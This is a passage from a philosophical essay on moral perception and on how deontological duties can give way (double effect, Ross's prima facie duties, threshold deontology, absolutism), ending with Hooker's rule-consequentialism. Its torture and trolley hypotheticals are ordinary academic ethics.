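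Vaccarino Bremner goes further and argues that particular facts can change the principles people act on. She borrows the idea from Kant's *Critique of Judgment*, which distinguishes applying a concept one already has from looking for a concept to fit a particular thing. In her example, Marisol has dinner with her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job, and talks all evening about her own career prospects. Her maxim, to share good news with a friend, passes Kant's test. If she notices that Lamar is uncomfortable, she may realise that she has been bragging, revise the maxim, and learn something about what friendship requires.

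This describes well what Marisol should do once she has noticed. It is less clear why she would notice, when she is enjoying herself and her maxim has already passed the test. Vaccarino Bremner suggests that the moral idea of humanity might draw her attention to Lamar's feelings. That idea gives her a reason to pay attention to him, but she may still not do so.

It is also uncertain how much of this is Kant's own view. Vaccarino Bremner finds little support in his texts for Herman's rules of salience, and she admits that he never consistently developed the role of judgement that she describes. The idea that Kantian agents have to learn to notice things comes largely from Kant's modern defenders.

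### When a whole community fails to notice

Both sides rely on upbringing, and some upbringings are bad. Dancy says it is probably too late for people who have missed the right education. McDowell thinks someone with the wrong training would need something like a conversion.

Kantians are more hopeful, mainly because other people can complain. Suppose a man learns that what he took for friendly teasing humiliates a colleague. Herman thinks he can stop at once, and may only later fully understand what was wrong with it. She calls the motive that lets him do this a "backstop", and thinks it matters most when people face "new moral facts", which their upbringing could not have prepared them for. Her examples include sexual harassment, date rape and the discovery that doctors were violating their patients' autonomy by deciding for them. The doctor with the extra tube might have learned his habits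 from colleagues who all did the same, in which case only a patient could have corrected him.

People also need words for what they are complaining about. Vaccarino Bremner describes how members of a women's group at Cornell University coined the term "sexual harassment" after discussing their shared experiences. Once the term existed, a woman could describe her behaviour as fighting back against a harasser instead of as badly controlled anger.

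Some customs make it hard to notice moral complaints. Herman observes that societies allow moral "time-outs", in which people enjoy things they would normally question. Boxers, for example, hit each other in ways that would put them in prison outside the ring. She thinks pornography may be another case. Its consumers may never ask what happened to the people in a violent film. She doubts that they are hypocrites, since hypocrites would at least be aware of a problem.

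The hardest case is a community that teaches its children to regard some human beings as things. An owner who hears a slave's complaint only as insolence can't learn from it. Kant's principle that everyone is an end gives the slave and her allies an argument, but the owner has to recognise her as a person before he can see that it applies to her. Herman's account of moral education starts from that recognition. Martin calls this a fairly sophisticated and distinctly Kantian skill to start from.

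For this reason Herman thinks the remedy must include institutions as well as individuals. Even fair rules can teach the wrong lesson if they rest on the authority of a ruler or a tradition, because people learn to defer. She wants citizens to have to justify their values to each other in public, with reasons that others can share. She admits it would be naive to expect this to remove the influence of the powerful, but she can't think of anything that would work better.

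Her later work discusses South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which collected testimony about the crimes of apartheid. According to Martin, Herman argues that the country could not in practice punish all the perpetrators, and that the commission instead acknowledged the victims' equal status by creating a public record of what happened. But the commission began work only after apartheid had ended, so it is not an example of a community correcting itself while the people who benefited from its blindness were still in power.

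## How deontological duties can give way

Someone who has learned to notice everything that matters may still have a duty that forbids her to act on what she notices. If torture is always wrong, she must not torture an innocent person even when she knows that a million people will otherwise die. Deontologists who reject this conclusion have to change the duty. Some limit what it covers, write exceptions into it, weigh it against other duties, or let it lapse once keeping it would do enough harm. Others hold that it never gives way.

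### Limiting what a duty covers

Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto a siding where it will kill one. But almost everybody condemns the surgeon in Transplant, who kills one person to save five with his organs. A common explanation is that the strict duty against killing is narrower than it seems, and the bystander does not breach it.

Two old Catholic doctrines support this explanation. The doctrine of double effect forbids a person to intend an evil such as an innocent death, whether as her goal or as a means, but sometimes permits her to do something that she merely foresees will cause a death. The bystander foresees that the workman will die, but his plan does not depend on the workman, since the five would still live if the man jumped clear. The surgeon's plan, by contrast, requires the patient's body.

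The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns what a person does and not what she intends. On this doctrine she may not cause a death, but enough good can justify her in failing to prevent one. Holding a baby's head under water kills it, whereas leaving a baby face down in a puddle is a failure to save it, which may be very wrong for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further acts that some deontologists distinguish from causing a death:

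- Removing a protection that the agent herself provided, as when doctors disconnect a patient from a machine to which they had attached him.
- Enabling someone else to kill, as when a man drives terrorists to a policeman because they will otherwise kill his family.
- Redirecting an existing threat, as the bystander does.
- Hastening a death that is about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling climber who would drag him down too.

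Narrower duties conflict less often. If the bystander had one strict duty not to let five people die and another not to divert a trolley towards one person, he would do wrong whatever he did. On the narrow view he has neither duty, so he can choose the better result. Deontologists cannot easily drop the distinctions that narrow these duties. If people had a strict duty never to let anyone die whom they could have saved, a woman with one rope would do wrong by throwing it to two drowning people, because she would be letting a third die.

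But the distinctions give different answers in some cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a siding that loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would go on to hit the five if the workman's body did not stop it. The bystander still only redirects a threat, but he now needs the workman to be there. The doctrine of doing and allowing permits him to throw the switch, while a ban on using people as means forbids it. Or suppose the siding does not loop back, but the bystander hates the workman and throws the switch to kill him, knowing that this will also save the five. He acts wrongly according to a theory about intentions, but not according to one about using people's bodies.

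The legal scholar Leo Katz worries about what he calls "avoision", in which people obey a duty in form while evading it in substance. Someone forbidden to intend a death can look for another purpose that the same act would serve, and then call the death a side effect. For example, a commander who wants to terrify a town into surrender is forbidden to bomb its people, so he bombs the railway yard beside the market at noon on market day. One reply is that people cannot choose their reasons at will, and that his have not changed. If he would cancel the raid on hearing that the market had moved, the killing is still part of his plan. This is a good test, but he has to apply it to himself, and he has a strong motive not to.

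Narrowing the duty does not help in the hardest cases. Someone who tortures an innocent person to find a nuclear device, for example, both causes and intends the suffering. Narrowing the duty also has a mixed effect on the agent's attention. The bystander has to find out where the track leads and whether his plan depends on the victim, which a bare rule against killing would not require. But many of these questions are about the agent's own part in events, and critics find this concern with keeping one's own hands clean somewhat narcissistic. The man who drives the terrorists can judge his own role correctly while hardly thinking about the policeman.

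### Writing in the exceptions

Some deontologists hold that a duty already contains its exceptions, a view called specificationism. On this view, "do not murder innocents" is shorthand for a much longer rule. The longer rule might exempt, to use the encyclopedia's examples, killing someone who is unwittingly about to kill you, or killing someone in extreme pain who asks to die. If the full rule contained every exception and settled every question of priority, duties would never conflict, and nobody would have to break one.

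The usual complaint about specificationism is that people write the exceptions after the fact. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and nobody thinks of ambulances until one arrives at the gate. Somebody then adds "except ambulances" and explains that the ban always meant this, but the added words record a verdict reached in some other way. Specificationists reply that just punishment needs finely distinguished wrongs, and therefore finely distinguished rules. That may be a reason to believe that a rule containing all the exceptions exists, but it does not help the gatekeeper decide whether to let the ambulance in.

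Particularists make the problem worse by arguing, as *Deontology* explains, that even if a rule had a finite number of exceptions, nobody could know that she had listed them all. And when a new case forces someone to qualify her rule, she sees that the qualification is necessary without consulting a further rule. If she needed one, she would need another to apply that one, and so on.

Some rules allow exceptions without listing them all. T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, says that principles leave wide room for judgement. McNaughton and Rawling use his remarks to construct a rule that forbids a person to do what she foresees will lead to someone's death "in the absence of special justification (such as self-defense)". They ask whether saving several people from another killer would be a special justification. The rule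 cannot settle this, because it does not specify which justifications count beyond self-defense.

So a fully specified duty might be a correct criterion of wrongness, but nobody could use it as a decision procedure. In practice, the agent has the short rule and her own ability to see when it does not hold. The charge of moral blindness was about that ability, which specifying the duty does not improve.

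### Ross's weighing

W. D. Ross held that one duty can give way to another, and he did not rely on a list of exceptions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he considered a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and finds that she could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. Ross argued that she should break the promise because, in these circumstances, her duty to relieve distress is "more of a duty" than her duty to keep the promise. G. E. Moore would have said that she should break it because she does more good that way.

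To show that his view does not merely restate Moore's, Ross considered a case in which keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good. He would keep the promise without hesitation, but someone who cared only about the amount of good would have no reason to prefer either act.

Ross called these prima facie duties and apologised for the phrase, because it suggests something that seems at first to be a duty and may turn out not to be. He meant that the promise really does count in favour of meeting the friend, even when the accident counts for more. His list includes duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, do good and not injure others. He derived the wrongness of lying from two of these duties, since a lie normally injures the listener and breaks an implicit promise to tell the truth. Neither duty is absolute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia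 of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reports that he would have lied to the murderer in Kant's example.

Ross gave his duties a rough order. The duty not to injure people is more pressing than the duty to benefit them, and promises, debts of gratitude and reparations usually outweigh doing good in general. Beyond that he offered no ranking. The agent's conclusion about what to do is a "considered opinion (it is never more)". McNaughton and Rawling, who defend Ross, call this the "no algorithm difficulty". Two people may agree that harm counts against an act but disagree about how much, or even about what harm is.

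Ross replied that his opponents were no better off. Someone who wants to produce the most good must sometimes compare knowledge with pleasure, and she has only an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to Moore, who believed in several kinds of good. Ross thought that people who value only pleasure have a similar problem, because an act affects pleasure in endlessly varied ways.

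It is less clear what can outweigh a prima facie duty. If good results can, the theory may collapse into consequentialism, according to the encyclopedia's entry on deontology. If only other duties can, a complete account of which duty wins in which circumstances would be specificationism again. Ross partly avoids the first problem because he counts doing good as one duty among several and gives it less weight than the others, so a promise still wins when breaking it would do slightly more good. But he has to accept that a great enough good can outweigh a duty, and he cannot say how great it must be.

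Ross deals with moral blindness better than Kant does in his essay on lying. He says that when two duties apply, which he thinks may be always, the agent must "study the situation as fully as" she can before she forms an opinion. But two pages earlier he describes an ordinary man who keeps a promise "with no thought of its total consequences", and he does not think the man is making a mistake. An agent who keeps most of her promises this way will probably learn of the accident only if she passes it on the way to her friend. She still has to remember to study the situation when one duty seems obvious.

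### Thresholds

Threshold deontologists treat moral prohibitions as almost absolute, letting them give way only when keeping them would be disastrous. Robert Nozick, a political philosopher, called such cases "moral catastrophes". Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, took the threshold position in a 1989 article on torture, as Alexander (2000) recounts in *Deontology at the Threshold*. On Moore's view, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but if enough people are in danger, torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

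Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, describes an image that Moore borrowed from Raz, in which water rises behind a dam but doesn't spill until it reaches the top. Similarly, a duty holds until the stakes reach a threshold. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty lives as a possible threshold for the duty not to kill. Moore put the threshold for torture so high that he doubted whether an Israeli security interrogator would ever reach it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* discusses a book by Uwe Steinhoff, another self-described threshold deontologist, who thinks torture is justifiable in a few cases of self-defence and denies that his argument is consequentialist.

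In the simplest version, the threshold is the same for every prohibition, and someone may break a prohibition if doing so would avert at least that much harm. This is hard to believe, because she would have to save as many lives to justify a lie as to justify a killing. On the sliding version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Samantha Brennan, who has written on thresholds for rights, points out that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing him.

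Suppose the threshold is always fifty times the wrong, so the agent may act if H is at least 50 × w. If we measure harm in deaths, she may kill one person to prevent fifty deaths, and she may commit a theft a thousandth as bad as a killing to prevent a harm a twentieth as bad as a death.

A consequentialist could add up all the harm in each outcome but multiply her own wrongdoing by fifty. She would then count a loss of 50 × w if she breaks the prohibition and a loss of H if she keeps it, so she may break it if H is at least 50 × w, which is the deontologist's rule. The multiplier can also vary, since she can count her own commission of any wrong as a loss equal to whatever threshold the deontologist assigns to it. The encyclopedia, citing 1982 work by the economist Amartya Sen, suggests that the sliding version may give the same verdicts as this kind of consequentialism.

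This helps consequentialists less than it seems to. Most of them think an outcome is equally good or bad from everyone's point of view, whereas on this theory I count a killing by me as fifty deaths and a killing by you as one, and you do the reverse. The theory also fails to match threshold deontology when a person's own future wrongs are at stake. Suppose a woman will kill two people next year unless she kills one now. The threshold deontologist forbids the killing, since two is far less than fifty. The weighted consequentialist counts a loss of fifty if she kills now and a hundred if she does not, and so favors killing now. To restore the match, the consequentialist would have to give extra weight only to the wrong the woman is considering now, and it is hard to see why that would make an outcome worse.

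Saul Smilansky objects that someone who lets consequences override a prohibition is a pluralist rather than a deontologist. Cook answers that the prohibition still decides almost every case, and that breaking it is somewhat wrong even when it is the right thing to do. For example, someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city owes the victim an apology.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, also thinks that overriding the duty leaves a moral residue, though she denies that the act is wrong. She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because somebody has put a bomb's detonator inside the man's body. Nobody would mind if Claudia were delighted, but we would be appalled if Janik were. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic-remorse",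 a term she takes from Stephen de Wijze. It involves guilt, anguish and pride, but not the belief that he should have acted differently.

This is a convincing account of how a decent person would feel. But a consequentialist can also want people to hate killing, since people who hate it kill less often. Johnson concedes that consequentialists might reach the same result, so Janik's remorse does not show that the prohibition was still in force.

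### One life short

Alexander's best-known objection concerns cases just below the threshold at which killing becomes permissible. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a bomb will kill 999 people in a building unless a police officer kills one innocent person. She may not kill that person. But if she tricks a passer-by into entering the building, 1,000 lives are at risk and she may kill, which saves everyone in the building, including the passer-by. It seems absurd that she can make a killing permissible by putting one more person in danger.

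In Alexander's own version, the threshold is 100 lives and the police want to torture a terrorist's innocent mother. A bomb threatens 99 hostages, so the police lure a man in a wheelchair towards it to reach the threshold. He was already close enough to risk injury from the blast, so he may even be better off for being lured.

Cook replies that the police may not lure him, because they would be using him so that they may use somebody else. If they had left him alone, 99 people would have died, so the plan should be judged against that number. The weighted consequentialism described above gives the same answer. In the table, the officer counts a killing she commits as 1,000 deaths and any other death as one.

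| What the officer does | People who die | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 999 | 999 |
| Kills the innocent person | 1 | 1,000 |
| Lures the passer-by, then kills the innocent person | 1 | 1,000, plus the wrong of luring him |
| Lures the passer-by, then refuses to kill | 1,000 | 1,999 |

The last figure is so high because she put the passer-by in the building, which makes his death count as her killing. If she judges the whole plan in advance, she should do nothing. But if she lures him anyway, only the last two rows remain open to her, and she has to kill. Cook himself accepts that once the man is near the bomb, the police may torture the mother. Luring him is wrong, but it gives them a permission they did not have before.

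A moderate could refuse to count people whom someone has put in danger to raise the number at stake. Alexander and Cook agree that volunteers should not count, since otherwise a crowd could make torture permissible by walking towards a bomb. But the man in the wheelchair did not volunteer, and it would be harsh to ignore his life because of someone else's reason for endangering it. If the moderate does count him, the police may torture the mother when they have tricked him but not when he has agreed to help. Neither absolutists nor ordinary act-consequentialists have this problem, because for them the extra person does not change the verdict.

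In another of Alexander's cases, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places. The police torture his mother until he reveals where one of them is. Only 99 are now at risk, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured her to save a single person. Cook says they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture throughout. It follows that these police may go on torturing someone to save 99 people, while police who begin with 99 hostages may not start. Cook adds that the torture was wrong from the beginning if the terrorist was only ever going to reveal where 50 of them were, which the police could not have known when they began.

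Alexander also imagines that the police torture the terrorist's brother and sister together, when torturing either would have been enough and the threshold justifies only one. He asks whose rights they have violated. Cook answers that the wrong is impersonal and belongs to neither sibling in particular. This resembles Kant's claim that a lie to a murderer wrongs nobody in particular, and it is no more satisfying. One supposed advantage of deontology is that it explains why victims, and not just anybody, may complain, and here both the brother and the sister would have strong grounds for complaint.

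### Where the number comes from

Anthony Ellis raised a more basic objection in 1992. A moderate thinks it wrong to murder one person to save one other, but right to murder one person if terrorists will otherwise blow up a plane with 400 people on board. At some number in between, murder must become right. Ellis argued that any such number would be arbitrary, because murder is wrong in itself, whereas saving lives matters because of its results, and no scale measures both.

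Moore argues in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that thresholds are not a special addition to deontology, because the most stringent obligation takes precedence in every case. When five lives are at stake, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save, and when enough lives are at stake, it is less stringent. This is a strong reply to the charge that moderates invented thresholds to escape counterexamples, because anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one to save five has already compared the two duties. But it fits badly with the image of the dam, in which lives carry weight only once the threshold is reached and so are not part of any comparison below it. Moore also accepts that he needs an account of stringency that does not presuppose the answer, and without one he is in much the same position as Ross.

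Cook replaces the single number with a range. Between, say, 50 and 100 lives, a person may either kill or refuse, and above 100 she must kill. This accounts for cases in which people are unsure what to say. It also creates two thresholds instead of one, and Alexander's trick would work at both. At 49, one more person makes killing permissible, and at 100, one more makes it obligatory.

To find the range, Cook would collect people's considered judgements and average them within each culture. Ellis had already objected that if everyone agreed on fifty and nobody could say why, their agreement would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that moderate deontology aims only to give structure to common sense, so common sense is the right authority. But he would disregard absolutists and act-consequentialists because their intuitions are contrary to common sense, so he would be choosing whose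 judgements to count by what those judgements are. His average could also depend on how the question is asked, as people's answers did when Bartels and Medin asked about the dam and the fish.

Moderates also have to say which harms count towards the total. Brennan thinks no number of minor headaches could justify a murder. She therefore requires everyone who benefits to have some minimum at stake, and at least one of them to have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects with a case in which a million people will lose their thumbs unless someone cuts off one person's arm. Brennan's conditions forbid cutting off the arm, but if one more person were about to lose an arm, all the thumbs could count. This is the same problem as in the passer-by case, and Cook avoids it by letting even headaches count a little. But if headaches simply add up, enough of them would justify a murder.

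Scanlon avoids that result by refusing to add up different people's complaints. He would rescue an electrician trapped in a television transmitter station even if doing so interrupted a World Cup match for millions of viewers, because none of them has a complaint as serious as his. But this makes it hard for him to explain why it is better to save the larger of two groups when everyone in both faces death.

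Johnson does not try to fix the number. She thinks the best we can do is adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. But she does offer a reason for having a threshold at all. Respect for people forbids us to treat them in certain ways, but it also requires us to acknowledge everyone our choice will affect. In her view, Janik does not really acknowledge the 10,001 people near the bomb if no number of people could change his decision.

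This criticism of absolutists is too quick. An absolutist can take the 10,001 seriously by warning them, searching for another way to stop the bomb, and grieving if she fails. But Johnson has identified a real difference in what people have reason to find out. Janik needs to know whether the bomb threatens ten people or ten thousand to decide about the killing if there is a threshold, but not if nothing could justify it.

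Cook's moderate has less reason to check the consequences. Cook thinks that in ordinary cases she will respect a constraint "without paying any attention to the consequences", and will deliberate further only when they come close to the threshold. This saves effort, but she needs some way to tell when they are close. The hospital clerk with the waiting list had no way to tell, because his printout did not mention the broken lift.

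### Refusing to bend

These difficulties give absolutism some appeal. The absolutist has no threshold to justify, and nobody can change her verdict by putting one more person in danger. But she has to say that the torture is wrong even if a million people will die. One way to make this easier to accept is to deny that deaths add up, on the grounds that each person suffers only her own death. If five deaths are no worse than one, however, the bystander has no reason to divert the trolley from the five to the one, and no reason not to divert it from the one to the five, which few deontologists accept.

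Other replies try to avoid the choice. One is to call the torture wrong but praise the torturer. This gives the person deciding no guidance, because she still has to choose between avoiding wrong and earning praise. Another is to say that morality forbids the torture but that, all things considered, she should do it. But then it is hard to see why she should care what morality forbids.

Bernard Williams held that situations of moral horror are beyond morality and even beyond reason. He thought people in them would just act, and he expected them to do what they had to do, such as torturing someone to prevent a nuclear holocaust. His view does not require anyone to ignore the catastrophe, and he may be right that a person facing it would not consult a theory. But she would have to recognise that her situation was beyond morality and not merely very bad. Williams therefore needs a threshold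 as much as Moore does, and he has ruled out reasons for putting it in one place rather than another. His view also makes it hard to criticise someone who tortures in a panic when ten minutes' thought would have shown that the bomb was fake.

Elizabeth Anscombe went furthest in the other direction. According to the encyclopedia, she held that such cases never present themselves to a truly moral person, because such a person realises that it is wrong even to think about violating a moral norm to avert disaster. The encyclopedia treats this as an impatient statement of absolutism. It also sounds like a defence of chosen moral blindness.

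Whether it is one depends on what the moral person refuses to think about. She might know that the bomb will kill a million people, and work day and night to find it, without ever considering using the prisoner's family to make him talk. She has ruled out an option without overlooking any fact. Many good people are like this in smaller matters. A man whose business is failing does not usually consider poisoning his aunt for the inheritance, and nobody thinks he has missed something.

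Refusing to think about the disaster itself is much harder to defend. Someone who stops thinking about the bomb, because thinking about it leads towards torture, will also fail to evacuate the city. Even someone who makes only the narrower refusal cannot discover a real exception, if there are any, because she never asks whether she is facing one. Anscombe could reply that there are none to discover, and that people who allow themselves to ask will find exceptions that do not exist. The first claim assumes that absolutism is true, and the second is the familiar argument about self-deception, which still needs evidence.

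Her refusal also fits badly with the distinctions that make absolutism bearable. Absolutists rely heavily on the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it, and some also rely on the difference between causing a death and hastening one. Nobody can draw these distinctions without examining the act in detail, so the rescuer on the mountain has to think about cutting the rope to find out whether he is forbidden to think about it.

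## How rule-consequentialism chooses its rules

Ross could say which duties usually matter most, but not how much good it takes to outweigh a promise. Cook hoped to settle the threshold for killing by averaging people's judgements. Rule-consequentialists have a two-step test for such questions. To decide whether she may break a promise, a person first asks which code of rules would do the most good if people generally accepted it, and then whether that code forbids breaking this promise. At the second step she does not compare the results of keeping and breaking it.

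### Adding up the value of a code

Nobody knows exactly what would happen if a society took up a new code, so the first stage uses probabilities. For each outcome the code might have, multiply its probability (p) by its value (v), which is negative if the outcome is bad. Then add up the products and subtract the cost of teaching the code:

Expected value of a code = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + … − cost of teaching it

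In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Brad Hooker (2020) illustrates expected value with an act that has a 40% chance of producing 5 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 3 units of harm. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. The expected value of a code of rules is calculated in the same way, but with many more outcomes. The probabilities have to be reasonable given the evidence, so a fanatic's certainty that his favourite code will bring paradise does not raise its expected value.

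The burden of teaching a code can affect which one rule-consequentialism selects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Code A, which is fairly simple and undemanding, with Code B, which is more complicated and demanding.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Value once people accept it** | n | n + 5 |
| **Cost of teaching it** | 1 | 7 |
| **Expected value** | n − 1 | n − 2 |

Code A scores one unit higher, although a society that had already learned Code B would be better off. Code B would score higher if the burden of teaching it were less than 6 units. The best code therefore depends on how easily people learn, and Hooker excludes future generations whose ability to learn has been changed by genetic engineering or some other breakthrough. The burden of teaching also recurs because, as Hooker and Fletcher (2008) point out in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*,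 each generation of infants starts out about as selfish as the one before.

No one has actual figures to put into the formula. Hooker and Fletcher admit that comparing codes involves enormous vagueness and guesswork. Rule-consequentialists reply that legislators also have to judge the likely effects of rules without precise figures, and sometimes judge well.

### Hooker's formulation

Hooker's version of the theory is the most discussed, and Holly Smith quotes it in full in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*. An act is wrong if the best code forbids it, and the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Internalising a rule means letting it shape one's motives, not just memorising it. Value means people's well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, and the calculation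 includes the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

Hooker chooses rules by their expected value because people cannot know which rules will turn out best. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he imagines a society that relaxes its strict rules about sex so that consenting adults can enjoy themselves, after which a terrible disease that nobody predicted spreads. The relaxed rules had the higher expected value, but the strict ones would have had better results. Hooker thinks it would be ridiculous to blame people for not following rules that could be identified only in hindsight. Like Mill, he also thinks that wrongness is closely tied to blame, so what is wrong must depend on what people could foresee. A philosopher could avoid this conclusion by separating wrongness from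 blame, but she would then have to explain why it matters whether an act is wrong.

Rule-consequentialists must also choose whether to judge rules by the effects of people complying with them or of people accepting them. Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, sets out a simple version based on compliance. A set of rules is best if universal obedience to it would have results at least as good as universal obedience to any other set, and an act is right if a best set permits it. Richard Brandt, the American philosopher who did much to develop the theory, judged rules by compliance in 1959. In the 1960s he began to consider the burdens of teaching them, and he later emphasised the effects of accepting them.

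Acceptance matters because rules affect people in ways that do not depend on obedience. Suppose a rule required parents to care no more about their own children than about strangers. Many parents would find the rule distressing before they acted on it, and some could obey it only by suppressing their affection. Even if every parent made the right choices, the children would lose something. The effects of acceptance are also important to Hooker's argument that his theory differs from act-consequentialism in practice.

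Hooker considers only new generations because adults have already learned a morality, and it may be a bad one. If a society has taught its people that women should be subservient to men, changing their minds will take great effort. Counting that effort against a new code would make a sexist code look better the more firmly people believed in it. So Hooker imagines teaching children who have no moral code yet. This gives the same answer for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although persuading adults to give up racist rules would have been much harder in a society that already accepted them. Some rule-consequentialists, including Dale Miller and Timothy Miller, think that the right code can vary between societies. Hooker also mentions an unsolved problem about who would do the teaching. The teachers could hardly have internalised the ideal code already, and if they haven't, teaching it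 will conflict with what they believe.

Following Brandt, Hooker takes "the overwhelming majority" to mean 90% because of a problem about punishment. If everyone accepted the code and always obeyed it, nobody would need rules about punishing people. Teaching such rules would still take effort, so a calculation that assumed perfect obedience would leave them out. A 90% rate is close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for everybody, and low enough for the code to need rules about people who reject it. Hooker accepts that these two considerations do not establish exactly 90%, and other philosophers dispute the use of any fixed rate.

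Hooker favours conventional morality when codes tie because large social changes tend to have unexpected results, which usually seem to be bad. This tie-break may matter more than it appears to, because if comparing codes is mostly guesswork, many will be too close to rank and convention will often decide between them. Convention could then bring back some of the existing prejudices that Hooker tried to keep out of the choice by considering only new generations. A code that made women subservient would do too much harm to tie for first place, but a milder prejudice might survive.

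How much weight to give the worst off is less settled. In Hooker's example, one code gives 10,000 people 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 people 10 units each. Another gives the first group 8 units each and the second group 9. The first code produces more total well-being, 1,010,000 units against 980,000. If the well-being of the worse-off group counts double, the second code scores higher, 1,060,000 against 1,020,000, and any weight above about 1.43 also favors it. The choice of code therefore depends on the weight, but it is hard to justify one number over another, and thresholds had the same problem. Hooker has not decided whether the theory needs the extra weight at all.

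### Judging codes by teaching them

Tim Mulgan, Dale Miller and Timothy Miller have proposed a different first stage. They hold that the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if a society tried to teach it to everyone, however many people ended up accepting it. The expected results include failures of teaching, since some children will learn something slightly different from what their teachers meant, and others will learn it but not care. Nobody therefore has to choose what percentage of people to assume will accept the code.

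Ordinary schooling might lead only 60% of people to absorb a strict code. Hooker has to consider the effects of raising that share to 90%, which might cause a great deal of misery. Someone who judges codes by the consequences of teaching them can consider how the society would do at 60%. Timothy Miller argues for this approach on the grounds that teaching comes before acceptance. Gentle and harsh teaching can lead people to accept the same code but cause very different amounts of harm, so knowing what people accept is not enough to judge the code.

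Paulson (2024), in *Internalizing rules*, supports the teaching version for another reason. He thinks internalising a rule continues the process of being taught it, with the learner taking over the teacher's job, so there is little reason to judge codes by internalisation alone. But he allows that the two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. *Acceptance based or teaching based rule consequentialism* (2024) concludes that the teaching versions are no better. They avoid an arbitrary percentage, but Hooker already takes the burdens of teaching into account, and the two approaches will probably select much the same rules.

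### The rules that result

According to Hooker, the code that rule-consequentialism selects would forbid people to attack others, steal, break promises or lie. It would also require them to do good for others in general, but this duty would be weaker than the prohibitions. If it were equally strong, people would have to fear being robbed by anyone who thought he could do more good with their money. The code would also include a rule about preventing disasters, which would limit the other rules.

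Some rules favour particular people. Children need someone who knows them well to take a lasting interest in them, and this is usually a parent. A code that tells parents to take special responsibility for their own children will therefore do more good overall, even though the time and money would sometimes help strangers more. Hooker gives a similar argument for friendship. People benefit from knowing that their friends will regularly try to help them, so the code would require people to give their friends some priority when sharing out their own resources.

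The code has to be short because every rule takes time and effort to learn, and people confuse rules when there are too many. It has to be simple partly for the same reasons and partly because exceptions are tempting. If the rule against stealing had a dozen exceptions, a person who wanted a neighbour's bicycle could probably persuade himself that one of them applied. The neighbour would know this and feel less secure. Kant used the suspicion of such self-deception to defend strict duties, and rule-consequentialists count the same risk among the bad consequences of a complex code.

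The code cannot require too much sacrifice either, because people naturally care most about themselves and those close to them. Sidgwick thought that people could care passionately about a few others or weakly about everyone, but could not realistically care strongly about everyone. If he was right, making people impartial would leave them half-hearted about everything. Even if he was wrong, the effort of persuading people to care about each stranger as much as about themselves would outweigh the benefit.

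Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, doubts that demanding codes are so hard to teach. Buddhist novices learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that no lasting self exists. Societies have also taught people to accept human sacrifice, witch-hunting and suicide attacks, and it is unclear that this took much effort if they began early. This last group of examples is weaker, since witch-hunters mostly sacrificed other people rather than themselves. The Buddhists are a better example, although teaching novices is easier than teaching 90% of people. Sauchelli does show that rule-consequentialists rely on a factual claim about education for which they offer little evidence. If children can learn generosity more easily than Hooker supposes, the ideal code will be more demanding than he expects.

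### Using the rules only to decide

Act-consequentialists can recommend nearly the same rules. R. M. Hare did so in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in childhood. At the critical level, they work out what would be best, which they need to do when choosing those principles and when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with perfect knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need the intuitive level. He thought everyone else should mostly stick to their principles.

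For Hare, rules are for deciding what to do, but an act's consequences still determine whether it is right. Philosophers call this partial rule-consequentialism. In full rule-consequentialism, the rules also determine which acts are wrong and when blame is appropriate.

Hooker illustrates the difference with an example. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you did. Nobody saw you, the truth will annoy her, and a lie would have slightly better results. You tell the truth because you follow a rule against lying.

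| | Partial theory | Full theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Did you decide in the right way?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Was telling the truth wrong?** | Yes, because a lie would have done slightly more good. | No, because the best code forbids the lie. |
| **Should anyone blame you?** | On the usual view, only if blaming you would do good. | No, because you did nothing wrong. |

Under the partial theory, you can follow good advice and still act wrongly, which is awkward. Hooker thinks the usual view of blame makes this worse. If scolding you did some good, it would be right to scold you for following the very rule the theory told you to follow. It could even be right to scold you for telling the truth when that was also the best thing to do. Act-consequentialists reply that how to decide, what is right and whom to blame are separate questions. Hooker grants that their answers are consistent but finds them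 extremely hard to believe. Some act-consequentialists could escape part of the problem by blaming people only for wrong acts they have no excuse for, and by treating the use of a good rule as an excuse.

An act-consequentialist looks for the rules that would be best for a particular person to follow, so a habitual liar might need a stricter rule about lying than an honest person. But rule-consequentialists usually look for one code that everyone can share. Hooker sees morality as a joint enterprise and thinks its rules should be suitable for public knowledge.

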